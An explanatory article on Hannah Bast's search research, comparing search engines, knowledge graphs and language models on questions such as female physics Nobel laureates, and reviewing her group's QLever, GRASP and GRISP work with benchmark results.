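# Hannah Bast on ChatGPT and large language models

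## Bast's field, and three ways a machine can answer a question

Hannah Bast is a German computer scientist who has held the chair of Algorithms and Data Structures at the University of Freiburg since 2009. She works on search, which includes finding train connections, documents and facts in a database. People now ask ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, many of the questions they used to type into a search engine. Bast has discussed ChatGPT in public, for instance in a 2023 broadcast with the astrophysicist Harald Lesch.

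Bast took her doctorate in Saarbrücken in 2000 and led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics there until 2007. According to the University of Freiburg's *Curriculum Vitae* for her, she was then a visiting scientist at Google in Zürich from April 2008 to July 2009. The university's 2018 announcement, *Freiburg computer scientist advises German parliament*, reports that at Google she developed a method that greatly speeds up the search for public transport connections, and that Google Maps has used it since 2010. The announcement was about the Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in which 19 members of the Bundestag and 19 outside experts had two years to draft policy recommendations. Bast saw it as part of her job there to supply facts about what AI could and could not do. She also gave a talk, *Transparency and fairness of AI and its monitoring*, at *The Rule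 of Algorithms*, a conference that the art and media centre ZKM held in Karlsruhe on 17 October 2019.

Besides route planning, her group works on search in very large collections of text and structured data. It builds all its systems from scratch, according to the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Hannah Bast*. Its flagship system is QLever, an open-source database for knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph (sometimes called a "knowledge base") is a database of facts stored as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics).

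Bast and Björn Buchhold first described QLever in 2017. The group's largest public QLever database holds over 160 billion triples from UniProt, a collection of data on proteins. It runs on a cheap standard PC, and the group claims on its home page, the University of Freiburg's *Professor Hannah Bast*, that it is much faster than commercial software on far more expensive hardware. That comparison is the developers' own, but others have since chosen QLever too. UniProt switched its own public query service to it in 2025, and in 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation chose it as the new engine for querying Wikidata, its large, openly editable knowledge graph. QLever handled only part of the standard query language until June 2025, when the group added the rest. The group also writes on its home page that most academic software is hardly tested and short-lived, because researchers' careers depend on counting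 publications.

The question "Which women have won the Nobel Prize in Physics?" shows how this kind of database differs from a search engine and from the technology behind ChatGPT. Of the 229 laureates up to 2025 in Wikipedia's *List of Nobel laureates in Physics*, five are women. Marie Curie won in 1903 and Maria Goeppert-Mayer in 1963. The other three are recent: Donna Strickland won in 2018, Andrea Ghez in 2020 and Anne L'Huillier in 2023. The 2026 prize went to Francis Halzen alone, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026*, so the answer is still these five. An answer can be wrong because it includes a wrong name or because it leaves someone out, and an omission is harder to notice.

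### Search engine

A search engine is a system that finds and ranks existing documents that match a query. Most of the work happens before anybody types anything. The engine collects pages and builds an inverted index, which holds, for every word, a sorted list of the pages that contain it. With nine numbered pages, part of the index might look like this:

```
nobel    2, 3, 5, 8
physics  2, 3, 4, 8
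women    1, 3, 8, 9
```

For the query "women nobel physics", the engine fetches the three lists and reads them in parallel. Only pages 3 and 8 occur in all of them. On the real web, millions of pages can match, so the quality of the results depends almost entirely on the ranking. A classic formula gives each query word a weight of log₂(N/n), where N is the total number of pages and n is the number of pages with that word. It multiplies each weight by how often the word occurs on the page and adds up the results. A word that occurs on every second page has weight 1, and a word that occurs on one page in 1,024 has weight 10, so "Nobel" counts for much more than "have". Web search engines combine this score with many other signals, such as links from other pages, and with neural networks that also match a page about "female laureates".

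The user gets a ranked list of links. One of them might lead to Yens Wahlgren's *five of physics foremost researchers* (2023), an article from Lund University, where L'Huillier works. The answer then comes from Wahlgren, and the user can check who wrote the page and when, and compare it with the next result. Whether the list of names is complete depends on the page. The typical error comes from a page that was right when it was written but is now out of date. An article from 2019, for example, will correctly name three women but omit the later winners. Wahlgren's article dates from December 2023 and is still right only because no woman has won since. The engine may also rank highly a page about women whom the Nobel committee passed over, since such a page matches the search terms.

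### Knowledge graph

With a knowledge graph, nobody needs to have written the list down. Wikidata's full data came to about 20 billion triples in October 2024, and the user describes the wanted facts in SPARQL, the standard language for querying knowledge graphs:

```sparql
SELECT ?person ?name WHERE {
  ?person wdt:P166 wd:Q38104 .     # award received: Nobel Prize in Physics
  ?person wdt:P21 wd:Q6581072 .    # sex or gender: female
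  ?person rdfs:label ?name .       # name of the person
  FILTER (LANG(?name) = "en")      # English names only
}
```

The codes are Wikidata's identifiers. Wikidata uses them because different things can share a name and one thing can have different names in different languages. Words that start with a question mark are variables. Each of the three lines ending in a full stop is a triple pattern, which is a triple with variables in place of some of its parts. The engine has to find every way of filling in the variables so that all the resulting triples exist in the graph.

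The pattern with the award matches about 230 people. The pattern with the gender matches everybody Wikidata records as female, a much longer list. The engine keeps the people who are on both lists, attaches their names, and discards the names that are not English. An engine like QLever stores the triples in several sort orders, so it can read these lists already sorted and intersect them, much as a search engine does with its lists of pages. It also has to plan the order of the steps. Fetching the names of all women in Wikidata before looking at the award would give the same result but take far more computation.

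If Wikidata has the facts right, the result is a table with five rows. Each row rests on statements that volunteers entered or that Wikidata imported from other datasets. The user can check these statements, which often include a reference, for example by opening the entry for Donna Strickland and looking at the one about the prize. The query is a precise record of what the user wanted to know. The engine returns every match in the database and nothing else, but the database may be incomplete. At one time, Wikidata listed only 9 of the swimmer Michael Phelps's 23 Olympic gold medals. If the award statement for Andrea Ghez were missing, the table would have four rows, and nothing in it would show that one was missing.

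Errors can also come from the query. The prefix `wdt:` restricts the search to a person's best-ranked statements. If an editor marked Curie's chemistry prize as the preferred one among her awards, the query above would omit her without warning. Queries for dates are also easy to get wrong. Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911, and if Wikidata attached both prizes and both years directly to her, nobody could tell which year belonged to which prize. Wikidata therefore adds a node for each award and attaches the prize and the year to it, so a query for the years has to go through that node using different prefixes.

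In return for this trouble, the engine can compute answers that no web page contains. *Sparqloscope* (2025), a conference talk by Bast, Kalmbach and colleagues on measuring the speed of such engines, opened with a query that ranks people on Wikidata by the number of pages linking to them. The slide also shows how a small mistake can break a query. It tests the language of `?label`, a variable that occurs nowhere else, instead of `?name`, so the query as written returns nothing. If specialists make such mistakes, casual users have little chance of writing correct queries themselves. *GRASP* (2025), a method by Sebastian Walter and Bast, has a language model explore the graph and write the query.

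### Large language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on such a model. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually a likely one, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. After "The women who have won the Nobel Prize in Physics are Marie", the network assigns almost all the probability to "Curie", and the program generates the other names in the same way.

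The program never looks anything up during this loop. Training produced a huge set of numbers, the weights of the network, in which the five names have no row or page of their own. The answer therefore comes from the training text as a whole and can't be traced to any part of it, so the user has to check it somewhere else. Asking the model for a reference does not help much, because it generates the reference by prediction too.

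A current model will almost certainly produce the right five names for a question this common. But after "Anne L'Huillier", the next token could be a comma instead of a full stop, and the sentence would then need another name. Jocelyn Bell Burnell would be a plausible one. She discovered the first pulsars as a doctoral student, and her supervisor received a share of the 1974 physics prize for that discovery, so many texts mention her close to the words "woman", "physics" and "Nobel Prize". A sentence that counted her among the winners would be a hallucination, which is a false statement that a language model produces as fluently as a true one.

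Next-word prediction can produce hallucinations because training rewards the network for giving a high probability to whatever token came next in the text. Truth matters only indirectly, to the extent that the texts are true and repeat a fact often enough. A sentence about an obscure laureate's birthplace still has to continue with the name of a town, and the network can be very good at predicting that a town belongs there but very poor at predicting which one. Developers train chatbots further, partly to admit ignorance, and this makes hallucinations rarer but does not rule them out.

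Long lists are especially prone to errors. Suppose a model gets each name right with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. Then it gets all five names right in about 95% of cases, but all 230 laureates right in only about 10%. Real errors are not independent, so these figures only illustrate that longer lists are more likely to contain a mistake. The procedure also doesn't guarantee a complete list, because the list ends when a full stop becomes the likely token. A model whose training text stops in the summer of 2023 will leave out L'Huillier, who won the prize that October.

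### Chatbots that search first

Few people now use a language model in this pure form. Current chatbots often search the web before they answer. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, and the program adds passages from those pages to the text from which the model predicts its answer. A passage with all five names makes the correct answer far more likely, even if the training text ended before 2023. The user also gets links to open. Search engines, in turn, now often print a generated answer above their links.

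The mixture has weaknesses from both methods. If the search finds the article from 2019, the model may faithfully repeat three names. The model can also misreport a good page, or cite a real page for a claim that the page does not contain. Users who see the link but don't open it have not checked the claim.

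## What Bast has said in public about ChatGPT

In 2023 Bast discussed the new AI systems with Lesch and the science editor Marco Smolla on *Terra X Lesch & Co*, a German public television programme that is also on YouTube. Schenk, who recommended the video on a website of the insurer ERGO, writes that the three discussed whether ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Bard and the image generator DALL-E are really intelligent, how large language models work, and how they differ from search engines and from programs written by people. They also discussed whether the new chatbots were already the breakthrough for AI, why they succeeded just then, how fast the development would continue, and what it would mean for jobs and society. Bast tried out AI systems live during the conversation, but Schenk does not describe these demonstrations or report any of Bast's answers.

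The University of Freiburg's *Information event on the use of ChatGPT in research and teaching* (2023) invited all members of the university to a two-hour discussion on 15 February 2023, where Bast and her colleague Frank Hutter were to "offer expert insights". The planned topics included the strengths and weaknesses of language models. The invitation went out six days before the event, so it does not record what Bast said there.

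Bast has also taught the subject. Her lectures on information retrieval in the winter of 2022/23 started six weeks before ChatGPT came out, and none of the 13 titles in the University of Freiburg's *Information Retrieval* mentions language models. A year later, the course page, the University of Freiburg's *Databases and Information Systems* and *Information Retrieval*, lists a lecture called "Language Models" for 30 January 2024. The two lectures before it dealt with word embeddings and with linear classifiers such as logistic regression. That is a sensible order, because a language model uses both ideas. A word embedding represents a word by a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum s of such numbers and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), for a yes-or-no question. Judging by the names of the data files,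 the students had to predict whether a film is funny. A language model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of token i is

```
p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + ... + e^(s_n))
```

With only two tokens, whose scores are s and 0, this is the formula for logistic regression. The exercise on language models uses a file of lecture transcripts, so the students probably trained or tested a small model on those. The video recording, slides and code are public and are the best place to find Bast's own explanation.

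Any remark Bast made in 2023 about the facts in ChatGPT's answers was probably about a model that answered without looking anything up. In a talk that December, *Warum auch ein großes Sprachmodell Dinge nachschlagen sollte* ("Why even a large language model should look things up"), Nejdl and Gottschalk (2023) described ChatGPT as a chatbot that generates its text with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and pointed to Bing Chat, Microsoft's version, for web search. Other researchers have since commented on most of the questions from the broadcast, but Bast may not agree with them.

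### Intelligence

In an interview with Wenke (2026), in *Erklärbare KI* ("Explainable AI"), Rolf Drechsler, a professor of computer architecture in Bremen, talked about how neural networks differ from hand-written programs. In the early decades of AI, researchers tried to write knowledge down as rules, for example that a chair has four legs, a seat and a backrest. Anybody can read and criticise such a rule, but the world has too many exceptions, such as an office chair on a single column. Today's neural networks learn patterns from billions of data points and decide by probabilities. They handle unusual chairs much better, but it is hard to follow how they reach a decision. Programmers also can't correct a mistake about chairs by editing one line, as they could with a hand-written rule.

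This does not yet settle whether the systems are intelligent, and much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by "intelligent". People who mean the ability to solve new problems can test for it without knowing how the system works inside. People who mean understanding will not accept a good test result as proof, because they also care how the system arrived at it. The first group has to repeat its tests with every new model, so a verdict on the ChatGPT of early 2023 is of little use for a model from 2026. The second group could in principle keep its verdict as long as the models still work by predicting tokens.

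In August 2025, the Science Media Center held a press briefing with three AI experts, *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). It addressed whether language models can lead to general AI, a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.

### Factual reliability

In the same interview, Drechsler warned of hallucinations, such as a recommended book that does not exist or an invented scientific reference. Vera Schmitt of TU Berlin went further in 2025. According to XplaiNLP's *Interview with BR*, a summary of an article from the Bavarian public broadcaster, she considers chatbots fundamentally unreliable for checking facts because their developers designed them to generate probable text, not to verify whether it is true.

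Schmitt's argument is strongest for new or contested claims. If a rumour started this morning, nothing in the model's training text can show whether it is true, but the model will still produce a fluent verdict. Web search helps only if someone has already published a good correction, and it may also return pages that repeat the rumour. The argument is weaker for well-documented facts, because a system that predicts text can still be right nearly all the time, and one has to measure how often it is wrong.

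A single error rate can mislead. Suppose two chatbots get the same 100 questions. The first answers 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. The second answers 70 correctly and 5 wrongly, and says it does not know the answers to the other 25. Although the second gives fewer correct answers, it is the better choice for somebody who cannot check them, because it gives only a quarter as many wrong ones.

To find out what web search contributes, one has to run the same model on the same questions with and without it. Search will look very useful if many questions are about events after the training text ends, and much less useful if they are about capital cities. A test with short factual questions also misses citations that do not support the answer. To find those, somebody has to open the links and compare them with the answer.

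### Relation to search

The question of how chatbots differ from search engines has changed the most since the broadcast. Lewandowski (2026), a search researcher in Hamburg, described in a February talk how the two are converging, with AI answers now in various positions on Google's result pages. Search engines first extracted answers from documents, for example as a short passage above the list of links, and only later generated them. An extracted passage can be wrong or lack context, but its wording comes from the page. When a generated answer combines several pages, the user has to check whether any of them supports it.

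Hogan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines*, start from the premise that the best kind of system depends on what the user wants to know. They observe that researchers have said much about how to combine the three technologies but little about the users, so they sort users' information needs into a taxonomy and use it to compare the technologies' strengths and weaknesses.

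The physics prize shows why such a taxonomy is useful. A knowledge graph is suited to listing all laureates born in Poland. A language model is better for explaining what a pulsar is and answering further questions, and a search engine is better for finding the new laureate's name on the morning of the announcement.

Even if chatbots answered every question correctly, using them as search engines would raise other problems. Suchanek lists several in *On Language Models and Knowledge Bases*, citing a 2025 paper written with Sadeddine, Maxwell and Varoquaux on the societal challenges of such use. One is that people may visit only chatbots and no longer the web pages. Many pages depend on their visitors, so chatbots may end up with less to find. Another is that language models may end up writing most of the web and then train on their own output. An error could then appear on many pages and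 seem confirmed. Suchanek also asks what happens when one user's question resurfaces in another user's answer, and when the model's provider is biased. Search engines can be biased too, since the provider decides on the ranking, but they show competing pages next to each other, while a single answer can leave out the other side without any trace.

Suchanek's next slide is titled "Structured data to the rescue". Structured data can help with wrong facts, but it does little for a newspaper that loses its readers.

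### Effects on work

For jobs and the economy, the German experience so far is mostly about who uses ChatGPT. Three years after its release, *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, reported that no app had ever spread so fast. Germany had the most paying subscribers in Europe and, outside the United States, the most users of the programming interface, which lets developers build the model into their own software. Users were younger, more often male and somewhat better educated than the population as a whole. Companies were much slower to adopt ChatGPT and were still experimenting with it more than using it strategically.

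These findings leave the question about jobs open. While most companies are only experimenting, employment figures can't show much of what happens once companies reorganise their work around the technology. The figures could also leave out some current effects, because employees can use a chatbot for their work even if their company has no strategy for it.

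## Bast's research on letting a language model query a knowledge graph

In GRASP, a method by Walter and Bast, a language model writes SPARQL queries and the answer comes from the knowledge graph. The first version of *GRASP* appeared in July 2025 and a revised one in January 2026. The paper is research on a method, not a statement of Bast's opinion of ChatGPT.

### From a question to a query

One of the examples in *GRASP* is the question "Who was the Governor of Ohio by the end of 2011?" A query like this one answers it:

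```sparql
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?person p:P39 ?term .                  # the person held some position
  ?term ps:P39 wd:Q17989863 .            # position: governor of Ohio
  ?term pq:P580 ?start .                 # start of the term
  OPTIONAL { ?term pq:P582 ?end . }      # end of the term, if any
  FILTER (?start <= "2011-12-31T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime)
  FILTER (!BOUND(?end) || ?end > "2011-12-31T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime)
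}
```

As with the Nobel Prizes, Wikidata has an extra node for each term of office. The end date has to be optional because a governor still in office has none.

A language model without help usually gets the query's syntax right, and often also the way Wikidata stores terms of office, because many queries use this construct. But it will almost certainly get the identifier Q17989863 wrong. Wikidata has 2.2 billion subjects with arbitrary identifiers, so the model makes up a plausible one. It also often gets the date conditions wrong if it can't try out the query.

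GRASP therefore gives the model a fixed set of functions for searching and querying the graph. The model writes a function call, a program executes it and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. For the Ohio question, a run might look like this:

1. The program sends the question with a general instruction. Apart from the names and addresses of the available graphs, the instruction is always the same.
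2. The model writes a short plan and searches for the entity "governor of Ohio". The program returns the ten best matches with their identifiers and descriptions, and the model picks the right one.
3. The model searches for the property "position held" and lists some triples about a former governor, which show how the graph stores the dates.
4. The model runs a draft query. If the draft has no condition on the end of the term, the result has dozens of governors. The program shows the first five and last five rows, the model adds the missing condition, and the program runs the query again.
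5. The model submits the final query together with a readable answer. If it finds no satisfactory query, it stops and explains why.

The entity search looks for matching keywords and beginnings of words, so "Albert E" finds Albert Einstein first. Keyword search works poorly for properties, because "born in" shares no word with "place of birth", so GRASP compares embeddings for those instead. The demo paper for *GRASP* reports an average of 10.7 steps and 22.5 seconds per question on QALD-10, one of the Wikidata benchmarks, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the language model.

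### Scores on Wikidata and Freebase

GRASP is a zero-shot method, which means that it uses a language model without training it for the task or the graph and without giving it examples of questions with their queries. The model may still have information about the graph, since its training text may well have included pages about Wikidata. A few-shot method adds some examples to the prompt, and a fine-tuned method trains the model further, typically on many examples from the same benchmark.

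Each benchmark consists of questions with a reference query for each. If T is the set of results of the reference query and G that of the generated query, the score for the question is

```
F1 = 2 · |T ∩ G| / (|T| + |G|)
```

A query that returns four of the five women with a physics prize and nobody else scores 2 · 4 / (5 + 4) ≈ 0.89. A query that returns all five and also five wrong people scores 0.67. The score for a benchmark is the average over its questions, here multiplied by 100.

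The main comparison in *GRASP* uses GPT-4.1 and up to 200 questions per benchmark. Freebase, an older knowledge graph, has been read-only since 2015.

| Benchmark | Graph | GRASP | GRASP with feedback | Best earlier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-10 | Wikidata | 72.5 | 70.6 | 71.0 (zero-shot) |
| QALD-7 | Wikidata | 79.4 | 81.5 | 72.9 (zero-shot) |
| WikiWebQuestions | Wikidata | 75.3 | 75.2 | 71.9 (fine-tuned) |
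| SPINACH | Wikidata | 40.8 | 42.6 | 39.2 (zero-shot) |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Freebase | 44.2 | 58.5 | 77.8 (fine-tuned) |
| WebQuestionsSP | Freebase | 52.1 | 62.2 | 80.7 (fine-tuned) |

GRASP leads on every Wikidata benchmark in the table, but sometimes only narrowly. Its 1.5-point lead on QALD-10 corresponds to about three questions out of 200. Its lead on SPINACH, a collection of difficult requests from a Wikidata forum, depends on the scoring. The three zero-shot scores in the last column belong to an earlier method, also called SPINACH, whose output Walter and Bast rescored with their own metric. Its developers had reported 45.3 on the SPINACH benchmark, which is higher than GRASP's score. On Freebase, the fine-tuned methods score far higher than GRASP.

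Walter and Bast also tested which parts of GRASP matter. When the open model Qwen2.5 72B could only run queries, without the search functions, its score on QALD-10 fell from 61.7 to 43.8. More powerful search functions, which accept a whole query as a constraint, did not improve results overall because the model often struggled to use them.

In the feedback variant, the same model checks the final query against the rules in the instruction, without seeing how it was produced, and can send it back up to twice. With GPT-4.1, the gains from feedback were large only on Freebase, and the score on QALD-10 fell, although the paper describes the gains as "across the board". Examples helped most where the test questions resemble the training questions. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, three similar examples raised the score on ComplexWebQuestions from 23.5 to 63.7, but on QALD-10 only from 66.7 to 68.1.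 Adding feedback to the examples made little difference and sometimes lowered the score.

On other graphs, with 50 questions per benchmark, most scores were between 49 and 65. Scores were only 17.3 on the map data of OpenStreetMap and 20.7 on the protein data of UniProt, where the queries are considerably more complex.

### Which errors remain

With GRASP, the model no longer has to remember who governed Ohio or which identifier the office has. But the original version did not force the model to look up identifiers, and the model often skipped the search and invented a property. On DBLP, a database of computer science publications, it used the plausible `dblp:author` instead of the correct `dblp:authoredBy`. The demo version of GRASP has an option that returns an error message instead of running a trial query if the query contains an identifier that did not occur in any earlier result. This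 option raised the score on one DBLP benchmark from 51.0 to 66.8.

An identifier can exist in the graph and still be the wrong one for a query, and the right path through the graph can be hard to find. DBLP does not link a paper directly to the papers that cite it, so a query has to go through a second kind of identifier. GRASP kept looking for the connection without finding it. Walter and Bast note that experts find this hard too.

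Some questions also need knowledge that is not in the graph. Another example from the paper is "Who published the most papers at the top 5 conferences in deep learning?" DBLP lists papers and conferences but does not rank the conferences. In the run from the demo paper, the model searches for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR by name, so the choice of conferences comes from the language model. Users who can read SPARQL can see the chosen conferences in the query and replace them, but other users have to trust the model's choice.

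Finally, the graph can be wrong. *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competing system, gives an example from DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia. For the question "Which country has the highest population?", a benchmark's reference query returns Mudikandam, a village in India with a recorded population of 9.2 quintillion. The query does not require the result to be a country. The paper's own system added this condition and returned the Commonwealth of Nations, which that copy of DBpedia lists as a country. Both answers are wrong, but the benchmark counts Mudikandam as correct. Smeros and colleagues found 11 faulty reference queries among the benchmark's 100 English questions, so a lead of a few points on such a benchmark is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

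### Does success rest on memorised data?

GRASP does best on Wikidata, which is probably also the graph that language models have seen most of in training. In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge from training contributes. They gave 11 open models questions like "Who developed Skype?" in three versions. The first had only the question, the second added the required identifiers (Q40984 for Skype and P178 for developer), and the third replaced these identifiers with random numbers and did not mention Wikidata. The researchers translated the numbers back afterwards.

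The models answered fewer questions correctly when the prompt gave them random numbers instead of real identifiers, though both should work equally well if the models only had to put the given identifiers together. On the popular benchmark QALD-9-plus, Mistral-Large answered 61% of the questions correctly with the real identifiers, 46% with random numbers and 6% with no identifiers. For Qwen2.5 72B, the drop from real to random was smaller, from 56% to 50%. Some queries contained correct Wikidata identifiers that were not in the prompt and can only have come from training.

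On MCWQ, a rarely used benchmark that is also about Wikidata, the best model reached 15% with real identifiers and about 1% with random numbers. Gashkov and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to memorisation as well. This is less convincing because MCWQ questions often combine many more conditions. The researchers reworded 140 of them to rule out clumsy English, but rewording doesn't make the conditions simpler. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model remembers the test questions or knows how Wikidata is organised. This matters because remembering the questions makes a benchmark score worthless, while knowing Wikidata is a real advantage, though not with a company's private data.

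GRASP's lookup step solves the problem of the missing identifiers, at least when the program enforces it, but the model can still use what it has memorised about the structure of Wikidata or about a benchmark. Results on a graph that the model is unlikely to have seen in training are therefore more informative. For the 2025 edition of TEXT2SPARQL, a competition for such systems, the organisers provided a small graph about a company. On this graph, GRASP scored 77.5 by Walter and Bast's metric, and the best participant scored 61.1. By the official metric, the scores were 50.2 and 47.9. The official metric penalises additional columns, such as names next to identifiers, which probably explains much of the difference. GRASP therefore works on an unfamiliar graph, but its lead is large only by its developers' own metric. A direct test would be to run GRASP on a copy of Wikidata with randomly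 renumbered identifiers.

### Smaller models and real queries

GRASP is slow and needs a large model. *GRISP* (Walter and Bast, 2026) fine-tunes a model with only 7 billion parameters on pairs of questions and queries. For "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?", the model first writes a query with names in place of identifiers. The program then replaces the names with identifiers from left to right. A search for "Pulp Fiction" finds the film and the literary genre, and the model ranks the film first. For "director", the program offers only properties that this film has in Wikidata. If nothing fits, it goes back and tries the next candidate. The final query returns Knoxville.

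All identifiers come from the search, so the model cannot invent any. But GRISP accepts a query only if the result is not empty. When the correct answer is "nobody", as it is for the question of which woman won the physics prize in 2024, GRISP keeps trying other queries, and one of them may return a wrong name.

On QALD-10, GRISP took 6.4 seconds per question and scored 44.5, while GRASP with GPT-4.1 took 22 seconds and scored 72.7. On WikiWebQuestions, which has its own training questions, GRISP scored 79.5, higher than GRASP.

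A method like this depends on its training data. In *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset*, Walter and Bast (2026) produced such data by running GRASP in reverse, from queries to questions. They started with about 3.5 million queries that people had sent to Wikidata in 2017 and 2018. Many of these no longer return results because the published logs were anonymised by replacing longer texts with placeholders. The language model explores the graph to work out what a query was for, repairs it, and writes one to three matching questions, which are its guess at what the user wanted to know. The first release, from February 2026, had about 200,000 question-query pairs. The current one has 335,450, over eleven times as many as the largest comparable dataset for Wikidata.

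Training GRISP on this dataset instead of all the earlier ones raised its score on QALD-10 from 32.4 to 49.9 and on SPINACH from 4.1 to 29.4. On SimpleQuestions, where every query is a single triple, the score fell from 90.5 to 41.4. Because a model that had improved on hard questions seemed unlikely to fail at the easiest ones, Walter and Bast had GPT-4.1 mini compare the outputs without the reference query. On SimpleQuestions, it rated the model trained on the new dataset better in 47% of cases and the other model better in 28%. Their explanation is that some benchmarks require queries to follow particular conventions, which a model can learn only from that benchmark's training set. GPT-4.1 mini can be wrong, but the result fits the concern about memorisation, since a high score may partly measure familiarity with the benchmark.

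### Newer results

GRASP did much worse in the 2026 edition of TEXT2SPARQL. According to Smeros and colleagues, whose system won, GRASP scored 0.33 on the English questions about DBpedia and 0.53 on those about a company, while the winner scored 0.72 and 0.85. The systems differed in more than their methods, because GRASP ran with the small GPT-5.4-mini, while the winner used GPT-5.2 and had example queries, including the previous year's test questions. But ARUQULA, another system that explores the graph step by step, scored 0.61 and 0.64 with the older GPT-4.1-mini, so neither the small model nor the step-by-step approach can fully explain GRASP's low scores.

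GRASP was more successful at entity linking, the task of finding the item in a knowledge graph that a piece of text refers to. In *Knowledge Graph Entity Linking via Interactive Reasoning and Exploration with GRASP*, Walter and Bast (2025) report winning one track of the SemTab 2025 competition with an F1 score of 75.8. The task was to link 84,907 table cells to Wikidata. For example, one row from a table of football matches contains "2014", "Group E", "3-0", "W", "Manaus" and "Shaqiri (3)", and the column headers are uninformative. The model guesses that the row is about the World Cup, finds the item for the 2014 tournament and looks through its parts for the group. It finds only the group stage as a whole, so it searches for "Group E 2014 FIFA World Cup" and finds the right item.

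In this version, the model may only use items found during the search, so it can't invent a link. It can still choose the wrong item or miss the right one. It is also slow, taking around 50 seconds per table row.

In 2026 the group extended this work to ordinary text. The University of Freiburg's *GRASP entity linking results* cover six language models and, for comparison, two specialised entity linkers on five benchmarks. The university's *GRASP material* also lists a paper on the 2026 WikiKGQA challenge, for which the group trained GRISP, and a talk at Schloss Dagstuhl, "A new challenge for KGQA" (question answering on knowledge graphs).
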